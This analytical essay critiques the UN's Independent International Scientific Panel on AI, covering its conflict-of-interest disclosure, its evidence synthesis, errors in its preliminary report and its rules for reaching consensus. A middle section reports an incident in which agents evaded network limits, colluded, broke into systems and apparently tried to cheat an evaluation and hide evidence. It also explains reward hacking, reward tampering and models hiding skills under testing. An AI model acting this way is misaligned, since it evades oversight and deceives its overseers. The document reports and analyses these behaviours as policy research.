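Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests with the preliminary report. They say explicitly that this is not evidence of capture by industry. They object that readers have to take the experts' independence on trust, and they compare the panel with three other bodies:

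- The European Medicines Agency publishes individual members' disclosure forms in searchable databases.
- The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

The IPCC's disclosure rules apply to the chair and other senior leaders, lead authors, review editors and professional staff in the technical support units, and they cover every type of report (IPCC, 2024). Someone who helps to write one chapter therefore has to disclose her interests, as the chair does.

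Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish every member's declaration of interests, as the European Medicines Agency does. They also want a standing committee with rules on recusal (stepping aside from work that touches one's own interests). They disclose in their article that one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the Advisory Body, which recommended creating the panel.

The UN may already do more to manage conflicts of interest than it discloses. Kahl writes that it assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. If so, the panel's practice resembles the IPCC's confidential model, and the charge that nobody manages conflicts is too strong. But readers still cannot find out whether the Meta employee was recused from work on a passage about Meta's models.

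The panel does not appear to have adopted public disclosure rules since July 2026, though pressure for them has grown. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies that the panel assesses. A tie through a shared donor is more remote than a job at the company, and it does not prove that the donors influenced what the experts wrote. But the panel would have been in a better position if it had disclosed such ties before a newspaper did.

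Declarations of interest matter more for people who hold several posts. Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel on AI and on an advisory board for the Alignment Project, a research funding programme of the UK's AI Security Institute. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit he founded, for a project he leads. The British government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but Kahl points out that the published answer did not address what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio. He argues that each institution checks its own appointment and may assume that another has checked how the roles affect one another. A public UN declaration could at least list all the roles in one place.

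### Whether to exclude company employees

The EU is much stricter than the UN about ties to AI companies. Its scientific panel under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was designed for 60 experts, and candidates must be independent of any AI provider, according to the European Commission. MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, says they may not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one when they apply or at any time during their term. This rule would disqualify the four UN Panel members who work for US technology companies, and probably some who have smaller AI businesses.

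The two panels have different powers, though. The EU's experts can alert the regulator to risks from particular models, so a biased expert could directly help or harm a company. The UN Panel only writes reports, and each member is one of forty.

The best argument for keeping company researchers on panels is that much of the knowledge about frontier systems never leaves the companies. Even the EU's panel needs experts with "deep, hands-on knowledge" of what leading AI companies are doing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. An outsider may read a published test result without knowing that the company's engineers no longer trust the test.

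This argument is sound, but it supports fewer company seats than the UN Panel has, or different ones. Employees usually cannot share confidential results, and the panel has to work from existing research anyway. They can instead help judge which published results to believe, which requires recent work on frontier models. Of the four, only Nickel has a biography that mentions such work. Tadesse's Microsoft lab applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. His experience is valuable to the panel, but not for the reason this argument gives.

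The panel could also get much of this knowledge without giving companies any seats. It may consult outside experts. Citizen Portal reports that a UN official told reporters in February that the panel would exchange information with private research labs. Former employees are another source, though some still own shares in the companies they left.

A total ban on company researchers therefore seems unnecessary for a body with so little power, as long as readers can see each member's interests. Company researchers could explain published results to the rest of the panel and let others write any finding about their employer or a direct competitor. The panel would have to publish members' declarations of interest and record who withdrew from drafting which passages. Its experts could adopt both measures, since the resolution does not prescribe their procedures.

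## Assessing AI from existing research

The UN Panel's forty experts are not allowed to test models or commission studies, so everything they tell governments comes from published research. Their work can still be useful, because an official who reads one study on AI rarely knows whether another contradicts it, and few ministries employ anyone who could find out.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites conflicting studies on jobs. One found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms. Another, using Danish data, found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A finance minister who had seen only one of these studies might start an expensive retraining programme or do nothing, depending on which one it was. Because the report cites both, its readers learn that the question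 is open.

The experts then read too much into the contrast by treating it as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The American figure covers young workers in exposed jobs, while the Danish one, as the experts report it, has no age limit. The researchers may have got different results simply because they counted different people.

The panel's assessment is stronger on economic forecasts, which differ by a factor of ten or more. It cites a large survey in which economists, AI researchers and forecasters gave estimates for several scenarios of AI progress. Most of the disagreement was among people who assumed the same progress in AI but differed on how labour markets would absorb it. Few officials would have found this result in the original paper, but it matters to treasuries because it implies that better predictions of AI's capabilities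 would not by themselves make their own forecasts much more reliable.

However, synthesizing studies does not confirm their results. In a United Nations press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the preliminary report's findings on the unequal benefits of AI "independently verified". The experts judged other people's studies independently, but someone would have to repeat the measurements to verify them.

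### The steps of a synthesis

A panel synthesising existing research first frames its questions and defines its terms. It then searches for evidence and decides what to include, for example whether a company's blog post counts. Next it weighs the evidence and states which questions remain unanswered. Finally, people who did not write the draft check it, and the panel responds to their comments. If the panel keeps a public record of these steps, readers can tell whether a judgement was carefully considered or only reflects the habits of the people who took part.

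The UN Panel has documented one of the steps well and the rest partly or not at all.

| Step | What the panel has published about it |
|---|---|
| Framing the questions | A definition of AI and a statement that it covers some of the most pressing issues, but not how it chose them |
| Finding evidence | No search method or cut-off date |
| Admitting evidence | No rule on unreviewed papers, company reports or news articles |
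| Weighing evidence | No common scale of confidence |
| Stating gaps | A list of seven areas, with reasons |
| Outside review | A plan to consult external experts after publication |

In July, Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its method for assessing evidence and ranking topics, along with the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback. This would take little extra work, since the experts must already have made most of these decisions, even if informally.

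Framing is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone cites a study. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the panel for defining AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who build them. He traces a drift towards this framing from the definitions of the OECD and the EU AI Act. If AI appears to act by itself, readers may look for faults in the machine before looking at the company that built it.

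Salvaggio is right about the definition, but his title overstates the problem. Elsewhere the experts write that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that developers engineer AI's persuasive power. They also name design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm in online influence, in a passage that Salvaggio praises.

Because the panel has no rule on admitting evidence, its reference list mixes journal articles with unreviewed papers, company announcements and news stories, and readers must look up each citation number to find out what kind of source it refers to. The panel also cites only a 2015 paper for its claim that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped". The claim may well be true, but a paper from 2015 cannot show what researchers are able to do in 2026.

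The experts also assess their own work. The panel cites papers by Yoshua Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf, Anna Korhonen and Tuka Alhanai. A paper Korhonen co-wrote supports the estimate that over 1,000 languages are ready for inclusion in AI systems, and an explanation of why chatbots get facts wrong comes from an article Schölkopf co-wrote. Leading researchers can hardly avoid this, and a rule against it would exclude the people who know most. But someone other than the author should decide how much weight a paper deserves, and the panel has not published any arrangement for this.

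### What the experts produced in 120 days

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the findings cover seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
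- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The experts begin their assessment of frontier systems with how quickly test scores have risen. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, the best models now answer about 95% of questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023. The experts also describe limits. In one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks.

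They then explain why such scores are hard to interpret. A model may have memorised the answers during training, which makes it look more capable than it is. It may also recognise that it is being tested and hide a dangerous skill, which makes it look less capable. Because these errors run in opposite directions, lowering every score would not correct for them. Many tests have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish very good models from better ones.

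Control over the technology is concentrated. Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of these, those in China 35, and those in all other countries 13. Some leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set these thresholds themselves and there is no standard outside check on them.

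These findings lead to the evidence dilemma. The experts call it "serious but not insurmountable" and describe three partial remedies: testing models on carrying out tasks instead of answering questions, studying what happens inside them, and continuing to measure systems after release. All three require money or access that most governments lack. The dilemma therefore results partly from choices about funding and disclosure, and a government that treats it as unavoidable may overlook the parts it can change.

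The list of gaps is the most useful part of the report for anyone who plans research. The experts could not yet draw confident conclusions on:

- whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks add up across an economy
- the overall effect on jobs
- how far AI helps non-state actors misuse chemistry and biology
- energy, water and other environmental costs
- the full effects of the AI supply chain
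- whether governance measures work in practice
- the long-term effects on individuals and societies

The list of seven areas does not include loss of control. The experts present the areas only as examples, and elsewhere they call controlling more autonomous agents an unsolved problem. Still, the omission is odd, given how much experts disagree about the subject. At the press event in September, Bengio separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and The Straits Times reported that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. An entry on loss of control could have set out which observations would strengthen or weaken the case for concern.

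### Mistakes that a reviewer could have caught

The experts had little time, and some of their figures are inconsistent. In the executive summary, they write that AI agents in automated chemistry laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold. In the body of the report, they twice describe the tenfold increase as an increase in "data throughput", but a laboratory can collect ten times as much data without discovering materials ten times faster.

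A productivity figure has a similar problem. According to the main text, the median forecast is that AI will contribute about 1.2% a year to productivity growth in the United States by 2030, but according to the footnote, 1.2% is the forecast for total productivity growth. If the footnote is right, the main text attributes all of that growth to AI.

The panel also reports a "1,000% surge" in the security flaws that Mozilla fixed each month in its Firefox browser, but the rise it cites, from 20 or 30 to 423, is at least 1,300%. In the disclaimer, the members affirm their broad "but not unilateral" agreement, where they presumably meant "unanimous".

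None of these four mistakes undermines the central findings, and they don't all exaggerate in the same direction. But many ministers will read only the executive summary, where the claim about chemistry is strongest. An outside reader could have found all four mistakes in a day or two. The Safety Report is better protected against such mistakes, since it lists outside reviewers from research institutes, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Reviewers from companies have their own interests, but the writers are free to reject their comments.

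### Whose evidence the panel relies on

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain how it corrects for relying on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They cite benchmark scores and the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Their criticism is right about some of the evidence, but these two measures are not the best examples.

The doubling time comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It depends on developers for access to some models but does not build or sell any. Its researchers published their method at a peer-reviewed conference. METR's figure describes past models, although Tucker and colleagues call it a forecast. The panel adds its own forecast that, if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

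Most of the benchmark scores come from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that tracks AI progress, but independent scores can also be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update to its mathematics benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Less than three weeks later, the UN Panel reported that the top score on FrontierMath had risen from 19% to 88%, with a chart that ended in the spring, before the update. The errors affected old and new models alike, so the rise is probably real, but the exact scores are less certain than they look.

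The criticism applies most strongly to the panel's account of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The experts report that frontier models found a 27-year-old flaw in one operating system and a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video program. They cite Anthropic for the project in which companies used such models for defence, but give no source for the two flaws or for a score of 83.1% on a test of hacking skill. Anthropic benefits if its model looks powerful, and readers cannot tell whether anyone else repeated the work.

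The Firefox figures in the same account have better support because they come from Mozilla's engineers, who had to fix the flaws. A company can exaggerate what its model found, but it has much less control over how many repairs another organisation makes. Mozilla worked with Anthropic's model and may have been enthusiastic about it, so its figures are not fully independent confirmation, but they are much better evidence than a developer's claims about its own model.

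Evidence from developers is also more credible when it damages their own interests. OpenAI gained nothing commercially by disclosing that its agents had broken into another company's systems, so this disclosure is more believable than a claim that its safeguards work. OpenAI may still have left out the worst details.

The panel could accept developers' evidence and state beside each important figure who made the measurement, who paid for it, and whether anyone outside the company repeated it. Governments could then decide how far to discount the figure. Banning developers' evidence would be worse because there is no other evidence on many questions about frontier models.

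### How quickly the findings go out of date

METR measures an AI model's "time horizon" by recording how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks, then finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

The UN Panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for this measure. The horizon would grow 8-fold in a year if it doubled every four months, and about 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven. A figure that was correct at publication may therefore be too low by a factor of three to eight when the next annual report replaces it.

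Other measurements give different rates. A chart from Epoch AI in the preliminary report shows the trend speeding up in October 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated the doubling time in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It used a stricter version of METR's measure, in which models must succeed 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives the fastest rate.

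| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel, slow end of its range | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Epoch AI's chart, before October 2024 | 6.6 months | 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI's chart, since October 2024 | 4.6 months | 6.1-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% success | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| UN Panel, fast end of its range | 4 months | 8-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

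METR's figure of 89 days was public five months before the panel's report, but it is outside the panel's range. One reason to be careful with the figure is that METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, about the level the best models had reached by then. Until METR has longer tasks, governments therefore cannot use this measure to tell whether the trend continued through the summer.

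The time horizon also covers a narrow set of tasks, and software tasks with clear answers are easier for AI than most office work. Eight-fold growth in the time horizon does not make a model eight times as useful or as dangerous. The calculation shows how fast one kind of evidence goes out of date, but other findings stay accurate for much longer. For example, developers still design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that will probably be true next year.

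The IPCC's cycle of six to seven years would be too slow for measurements like these. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the time horizon would grow more than 1,000-fold in six years. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but a chapter on AI agents would still be out of date within two years. A long cycle works for climate science because the quantities it studies change more slowly.

As a compromise, the Safety Report published two short updates, in October and November 2025, between its full editions of January 2025 and February 2026. The updates covered only the topics where the evidence had changed most. But the first came nine months after the January edition, and at the rates the UN Panel cites, the time horizon would have grown between two and five times in that period.

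A yearly report seems about right for findings that change slowly, such as who controls computing power or which languages AI serves badly. The panel could publish fast-changing figures on a web page and update them every few months, giving each figure a date and an estimate of how long it will stay accurate. That would also leave the experts more time to review the rest.

### The September brief

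The brief on the Hugging Face breach from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a test of how quickly experts can respond to an event. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on their network access, communicated with each other when they were supposed to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems as well. According to the panel, no human directed the individual steps.

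On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on the breach (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The panel released its brief 26 days later. It had planned briefs on topics such as the environment, child safety and governance measures, and had reserved the right to add others.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The panel used wider research to explain these facts. It distinguishes two kinds of failure. An AI system may make a mistake because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and a more capable system will usually make fewer such mistakes. But if a system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users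 want, greater capability makes the problem worse, because the system gets better at achieving that goal.

The experts also explain how training can produce such goals. Developers train agents by rewarding them for good results, but an agent may find a way to score well without doing the task as intended (reward hacking) or interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). Knowing this can help officials see why making the next model smarter may not solve the problem.

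The experts also note in the brief that no company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, a finding that the investigators of a single incident could not easily have reached. This is a good argument for sharing incident reports across borders, as airlines do, although the experts present other industries' practices as options without recommending any.

The panel describes the agents' goal less precisely than METR does. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, the experts say the agents shared the goal of "cheating" on an evaluation and hiding the evidence. METR found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. Both accounts can be true, since an agent that understands the scoring can cheat more easily. But the difference matters for choosing precautions, because hiding the answers better would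 help against theft but not against agents trying to study the scoring.

### Where the brief goes beyond the incident

The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It treats the breach as a warning of one possible route to loss of control, and describes more serious outcomes only as possible, without giving a probability or date. This is sensible, because one cannot tell from a single incident how often such incidents happen or how much worse they could get.

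The press release is less careful. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". But it also describes the immediate lesson of the breach as a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices. If OpenAI neglected these practices, we can learn little from the breach about whether they would have worked. To show that the traditional model is failing, the experts would need cases in which a company applied it properly and agents still got out. The wider research in the brief may support their concern about future agents, but their conclusion in the press release is about present safeguards.

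In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the breach was a failure of oversight by the company, but that the panel treats it mainly as a fault in the model. They say this makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from legal liability. They also question why the panel chose this incident, and agents in general, as its first subject.

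The panel does describe how several of OpenAI's safeguards failed at once. But it calls the agents' misaligned goals the "more insidious and grave concern", a judgement about the future that the incident alone cannot support. Tucker and colleagues have a weaker case if they mean that liability would be enough. A company that faces heavy damages has a reason to contain its agents, but it still needs to know how. Governments need both kinds of analysis, and a panel with so many computer scientists was more likely to provide the technical one.

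The choice of incident is easier to defend. Two companies had disclosed what happened and outside investigators had examined it, so the evidence was unusually good. But well-documented incidents may not be typical, and briefs chosen this way will leave out companies that hide their failures.

The panel has not documented any outside review of the brief, which it released unedited. It promises to post updated versions and keep earlier ones available, which lets readers see what changes. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* (2026), Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the brief, but he did so on the day it came out. By then journalists around the world had quoted it, and few of them will report a correction.

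Two more weeks would have given a dozen specialists time to read a short paper, but the panel would have missed the week when world leaders met in New York. The agents' activity had already stopped, so governments did not need the brief that week to contain it, and a delay would have reduced the attention the brief received more than it reduced safety. A fast, unreviewed brief would be much easier to justify during an ongoing incident. In either case, the panel could ask a standing group of outside reviewers to comment within a week and publish their comments with the text.

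### Bodies that can test models or trigger action

A testing institute can answer questions that nobody has studied yet. The UK AI Security Institute examines frontier models itself, sometimes before their release, so British ministers can ask it whether a new model can help with cyberattacks instead of waiting for published research. But the institute serves one government, relies largely on voluntary agreements with developers for early access, and may have to keep some results secret. Other countries cannot assume that it will test what matters to them, such as fraud on East African mobile payment systems.

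The EU's scientific panel is closer in form to the UN Panel because it also consists of independent experts, but it has the advantage of a link to a regulator. If the experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, the AI Act allows them to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, and it may appoint members of the panel to help. The experts can also ask the Commission to obtain information they need for their own work.

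An alert from an EU expert may start a legal process against a company, so the expert has to consider whether the evidence would survive a challenge. The UN Panel has no comparable power, so its experts can describe an early and uncertain sign of danger without accusing anyone. That freedom is valuable when the evidence is weak, and a panel with enforcement powers would probably lose some of it.

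The three kinds of body therefore depend on one another. Testing institutes produce results, a regulator's panel can act on them within its territory, and the UN Panel can compare them and pass them on to countries that have neither an institute nor a regulator's panel. The UN Panel can do this well only if the institutes publish enough detail for outsiders to judge their tests.

### Commissioning studies and getting access to models

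When the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, it could let the UN Panel commission research. The Panel's experts could then fill some of the gaps on their list, especially on subjects that neither companies nor rich governments have much reason to fund. One such subject is safety testing in languages with little training data, in which models are more likely to produce unsafe answers than in English.

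But the panel would then have to assess studies it had chosen and paid for, a milder form of the problem it sees in the developers. Its unpaid members would also have to write contracts and supervise researchers while preparing a yearly report. A separate UN research fund with its own board could avoid both difficulties, although governments would have to pay for it.

Getting direct access to models would be harder still. The experts note that some promising methods, such as checking a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, only work if outsiders get deeper access than developers usually allow. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse such access to a panel that includes employees of Google DeepMind and Meta. A testing institute with secure computers and full-time staff is better suited to this work.

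The easiest option, which needs no change to the mandate, is for the panel to turn its list of gaps into specific questions, such as how often a given safeguard fails in Swahili, and invite testing institutes and universities to answer them before the next report. The panel could also ask developers for particular results and publish the requests, together with any refusals. Companies could still refuse, but governments would at least know which questions the companies had declined to answer.

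## Rules for reaching agreement among experts

The UN Panel's members need a rule for deciding when a contested sentence may go into a report. The table compares five such rules for a panel of forty.

| Rule | Who can block a sentence | What happens to dissent | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one member | It removes or softens the sentence, usually without a trace | Every member could live with every sentence |
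| Broad consensus | Nobody has a veto, and whoever runs the meeting judges how much objection is too much | A disclaimer admits that it exists | Most members support the report as a whole |
| Two-thirds majority | Any 14 members | The minority loses the vote but may add a note | At least 27 members accepted the sentence |
| Decision by the chair | The chair | The chair hears it and may publish it | The chair found the sentence sound after hearing objections |
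| All credible positions | Nobody, once a position counts as credible | It appears next to the other views | Serious experts disagree, in unknown proportions |

Suppose 35 panel members accept a forecast that AI agents will manage week-long software projects within a year, and five reject it. Under unanimity, the five can block the forecast or insist on changing "will" to "may". Under a two-thirds rule, the forecast passes. Under broad consensus or a chair's decision, the outcome depends on how much weight whoever makes the judgment gives to the five members' objections. If the panel publishes all credible positions, readers see both views and the reasons for each.

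A panel that publishes every credible position still has to decide which positions are credible. At the press conference on the preliminary report, Yoshua Bengio said that some researchers think AI progress has reached a plateau. According to the United Nations transcript, which is automatic and unofficial, he added that there was no evidence for this, though companies could hit a wall the next month. Such a panel would have to decide whether to include the plateau view, and its members might disagree about that as much as about the forecast.

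### What the UN Panel's members agreed to

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has described its threshold for agreement in two ways that do not quite match. In the disclaimer to its preliminary report, the panel states that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". But when Maria Ressa presented the report, she told reporters, "It is the minimum we all agree on." She said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that everything in the report had met that standard.

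The forty members would not need the disclaimer if they agreed on everything in the report. Ressa may have meant that they agreed on the main findings, or that nobody objected strongly enough to keep a sentence out. The National reported her account more loosely, as a requirement of broad scientific consensus. The disclaimer is more reliable than her remark at a press conference because it is part of the report.

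The panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure. The fullest public account of its methods is Bengio's June briefing to the General Assembly (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members ranked the seven working groups and chose where they could contribute most. A volunteer facilitator kept each group on schedule but had no extra say. All members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, and the whole panel met weekly. After meeting in Madrid in April, the members also formed a small editorial group for urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group.

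This account covers who could speak about a sentence, but not what happened if members still disagreed afterwards. At the same briefing, the EU's representative asked how the panel adjudicated "genuine scientific disagreements" and how these would appear in the report. The panel described its process in the report two weeks later, giving the number of meetings but no threshold for agreement.

The editorial group may have had considerable influence. Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, so many decisions must have been urgent by the end. Any member could join the group's meetings. This is a real safeguard, but it favours members with time to spare, since most already had two or three meetings a week.

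*Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), an EU implementing regulation, requires the experts on the EU's scientific panel to adopt written rules of procedure by simple majority, in agreement with their secretariat. The rules must cover voting, including by a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. The experts must review the rules at least every two years. The UN Panel could adopt similar rules without a new resolution.

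The preliminary report mentions some disagreements, but readers cannot always tell who disagrees. In a box on elections, the panel writes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference, while others dispute this. It does not say how many experts are on each side or whether any are panel members.

Still, all forty members could accept that sentence, whatever they think about the elections, because it describes a dispute without taking a side. The panel says its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreements, so members can agree on how to report a claim without agreeing on the claim itself. But if they wrote every difficult passage this way, governments would learn little except that experts disagree, so the panel sometimes has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to state a finding.

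### The Safety Report gives its chair the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out principles and procedures for the first Safety Report, gives the chair final authority over the content, "including wording in the final version". The chair and secretariat first try to reach consensus among the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, most of them government nominees. If the members still disagree after their meetings, the chair decides.

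The chair then shows panel members a near-final version of the report. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report must also state where experts in the wider field agree, and where and why they disagree. This matters because the panel could agree on a point that many other researchers dispute.

No adviser can veto a sentence, and the chair cannot easily hide an adviser's objection. It is also clear whom to blame for a mistake. But the chair's views can shape hundreds of wording choices throughout the report, and a footnote cannot correct them all. An adviser would have to object to the report's overall emphasis, which is harder to do in a footnote than objecting to a number.

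The procedures give members of the Expert Advisory Panel the right to record dissent, but do not extend it to the writers or the senior advisers whom the chair appoints. A specialist who drafted the passage on cyberattacks and disagrees with the final version therefore has a weaker right to object in print than a government nominee who works on something else. The chair could give writers the same right and still make the final decisions.

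The UK government wrote these procedures for the two versions of the first report and planned to review them before later ones. In July 2025, with the second report in preparation, it still described the same approach to consensus and dissent.

As chair, Bengio is responsible for the Safety Report, but readers cannot assume that he or any other contributor agrees with every sentence in it. According to the disclaimer in the November 2025 update, which the UK government published, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it.

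### How IPCC authors handle disagreement

IPCC authors have to agree on a draft among themselves long before governments begin line-by-line approval. The IPCC's procedures do not require authors to vote. Lead authors should identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support and give the arguments for each. Review editors, who are separate from the authors, check that the text reflects genuine controversies.

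IPCC authors can also adjust how much confidence they express instead of arguing over whether to include a claim. Someone who would reject an unqualified statement may accept it with "medium confidence". Without a shared scale of confidence, the UN Panel's members can soften a sentence only with words such as "may", which readers will interpret differently.

Climate authors also have the advantage of working in a field where research has had more time to converge. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, describe consensus as the end of a long process in which researchers repeat results and reach the same conclusion by several methods. Their examples include the safety of approved genetically modified crops, on which decades of studies converged. Velasco and colleagues think scientists have not yet reached a consensus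 on what AI is or what effects it can have.

A panel on AI has to create much of its agreement in meetings, whereas a panel on climate can often report agreement that already exists among researchers. The AI panel's members may have good reasons for settling on a statement, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the statement is true than existing agreement among researchers would be.

### Forty members and one contested sentence

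Unanimity is a strict rule. If each of the forty members has a 98% chance of accepting a sound but contested sentence, independently of the others, the chance that all forty accept it is 0.98^40, or about 45%. If each member's chance of accepting it falls to 95%, the chance that all forty do drops to about 13%.

Under a two-thirds rule, the sentence needs 27 of 40 votes and would pass almost every time in both cases. The table also includes a stricter rule that requires 36 votes, or nine-tenths of the panel.

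| Chance that each member accepts | Unanimity | 36 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 45% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 13% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.90 | 1.5% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.80 | Almost 0% | 8% | 98% |
| 0.60 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 21% |

Even if every member accepted 98% of the contested sentences, a unanimity rule would remove more than half of them. The same arithmetic explains why the UN Panel needs its disclaimer. In a report with 100 contested sentences, a member who accepts each one with probability 0.98 has only a 13% chance of accepting them all, so most members would disagree with at least one.

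But a rule that allows sound sentences also allows bad ones. The last row could describe a weak claim that appeals to many members because it fits what they already believe. Such a claim would pass a two-thirds vote about one time in five but would almost never get 36 votes.

While states were still negotiating the UN Panel, Morse, Trager and Lall nevertheless favoured a two-thirds rule in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). In their submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Advisory Council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The same majority could change the wording, and the report would include notes of dissenting opinions. They argued that an AI panel would cover a broader range of issues than any traditional scientific panel, and that the General Assembly already decides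 its most important questions by two-thirds.

The first argument against unanimity is good, since more subjects give members more to disagree about. The comparison with the General Assembly is less convincing. States vote there on what they want to do, and majority voting is a fair way to choose between their preferences. But 27 experts can be wrong about a fact, and their votes do not strengthen the evidence for it. A vote is useful to a scientific panel mainly because it shows how many members find the evidence persuasive.

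### Why members do not decide independently

The calculation assumes that members decide independently, but real experts read the same papers, trained in the same fields and listen to one another. If the forty members formed eight groups of five, each voting as a bloc with a 0.95 probability of approving a sentence, the sentence would pass unanimously about 66% of the time instead of 13%. Unanimity is easier to reach among people who think alike, but it is weaker evidence that the sentence is correct.

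The UN Panel may be closer to this second case. Ressa told the General Assembly that members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on the overwhelming majority of issues, although she described moments of "hair-tearing frustration". The 45% and 13% figures are therefore not estimates of how often its members would agree.

Majority rules also create a problem when members from the same field share a view. Under a two-thirds rule, the panel's computer scientists could adopt a sentence about wages over the objections of its only economist and every other member outside their field. If adoption required 36 votes, any five members could block the sentence.

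Discussion also changes how likely members are to accept a sentence. A doubtful member may accept it after learning that another team repeated the study, which is how deliberation should work. She may also accept it because the meeting has run late, because a Turing Award winner supports the sentence, or because a colleague has promised to support her paragraph in return. Members often revise the sentence during discussion, and more of them accept it because it now claims less.

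The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a lone objector is right, as sometimes happens, because it counts every objection only as an obstacle to the sound sentence. One stubborn member might have kept the exaggerated claim about materials discovery out of the preliminary report. A good rule should require the majority to answer such an objection without letting one person delete a sound finding.

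The IPCC's guidance for authors warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them. The UN Panel's members could do this in a few minutes for each contested sentence. If they wrote down their assessments again after the discussion, they could see how many people had changed their minds and ask why.

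### A rule the UN Panel could adopt

The UN Panel could combine a high threshold for its findings with a right to publish dissent. Most sentences would need no vote, because they would pass by silence unless a member challenged them in writing with a reason. For those that someone challenged, the rule could work as follows:

- **Threshold:** Members record their views privately, discuss the sentence and then vote. With 36 votes, it appears as a finding of the panel. With 27 to 35, it appears as a majority view, with the number of votes. With fewer than 27, it can appear only as one of several positions, and only if at least five members consider it credible.
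- **Dissent:** Any member on the losing side may add up to 100 words of reasons and evidence next to the sentence. Members may sign their dissent or leave it anonymous.
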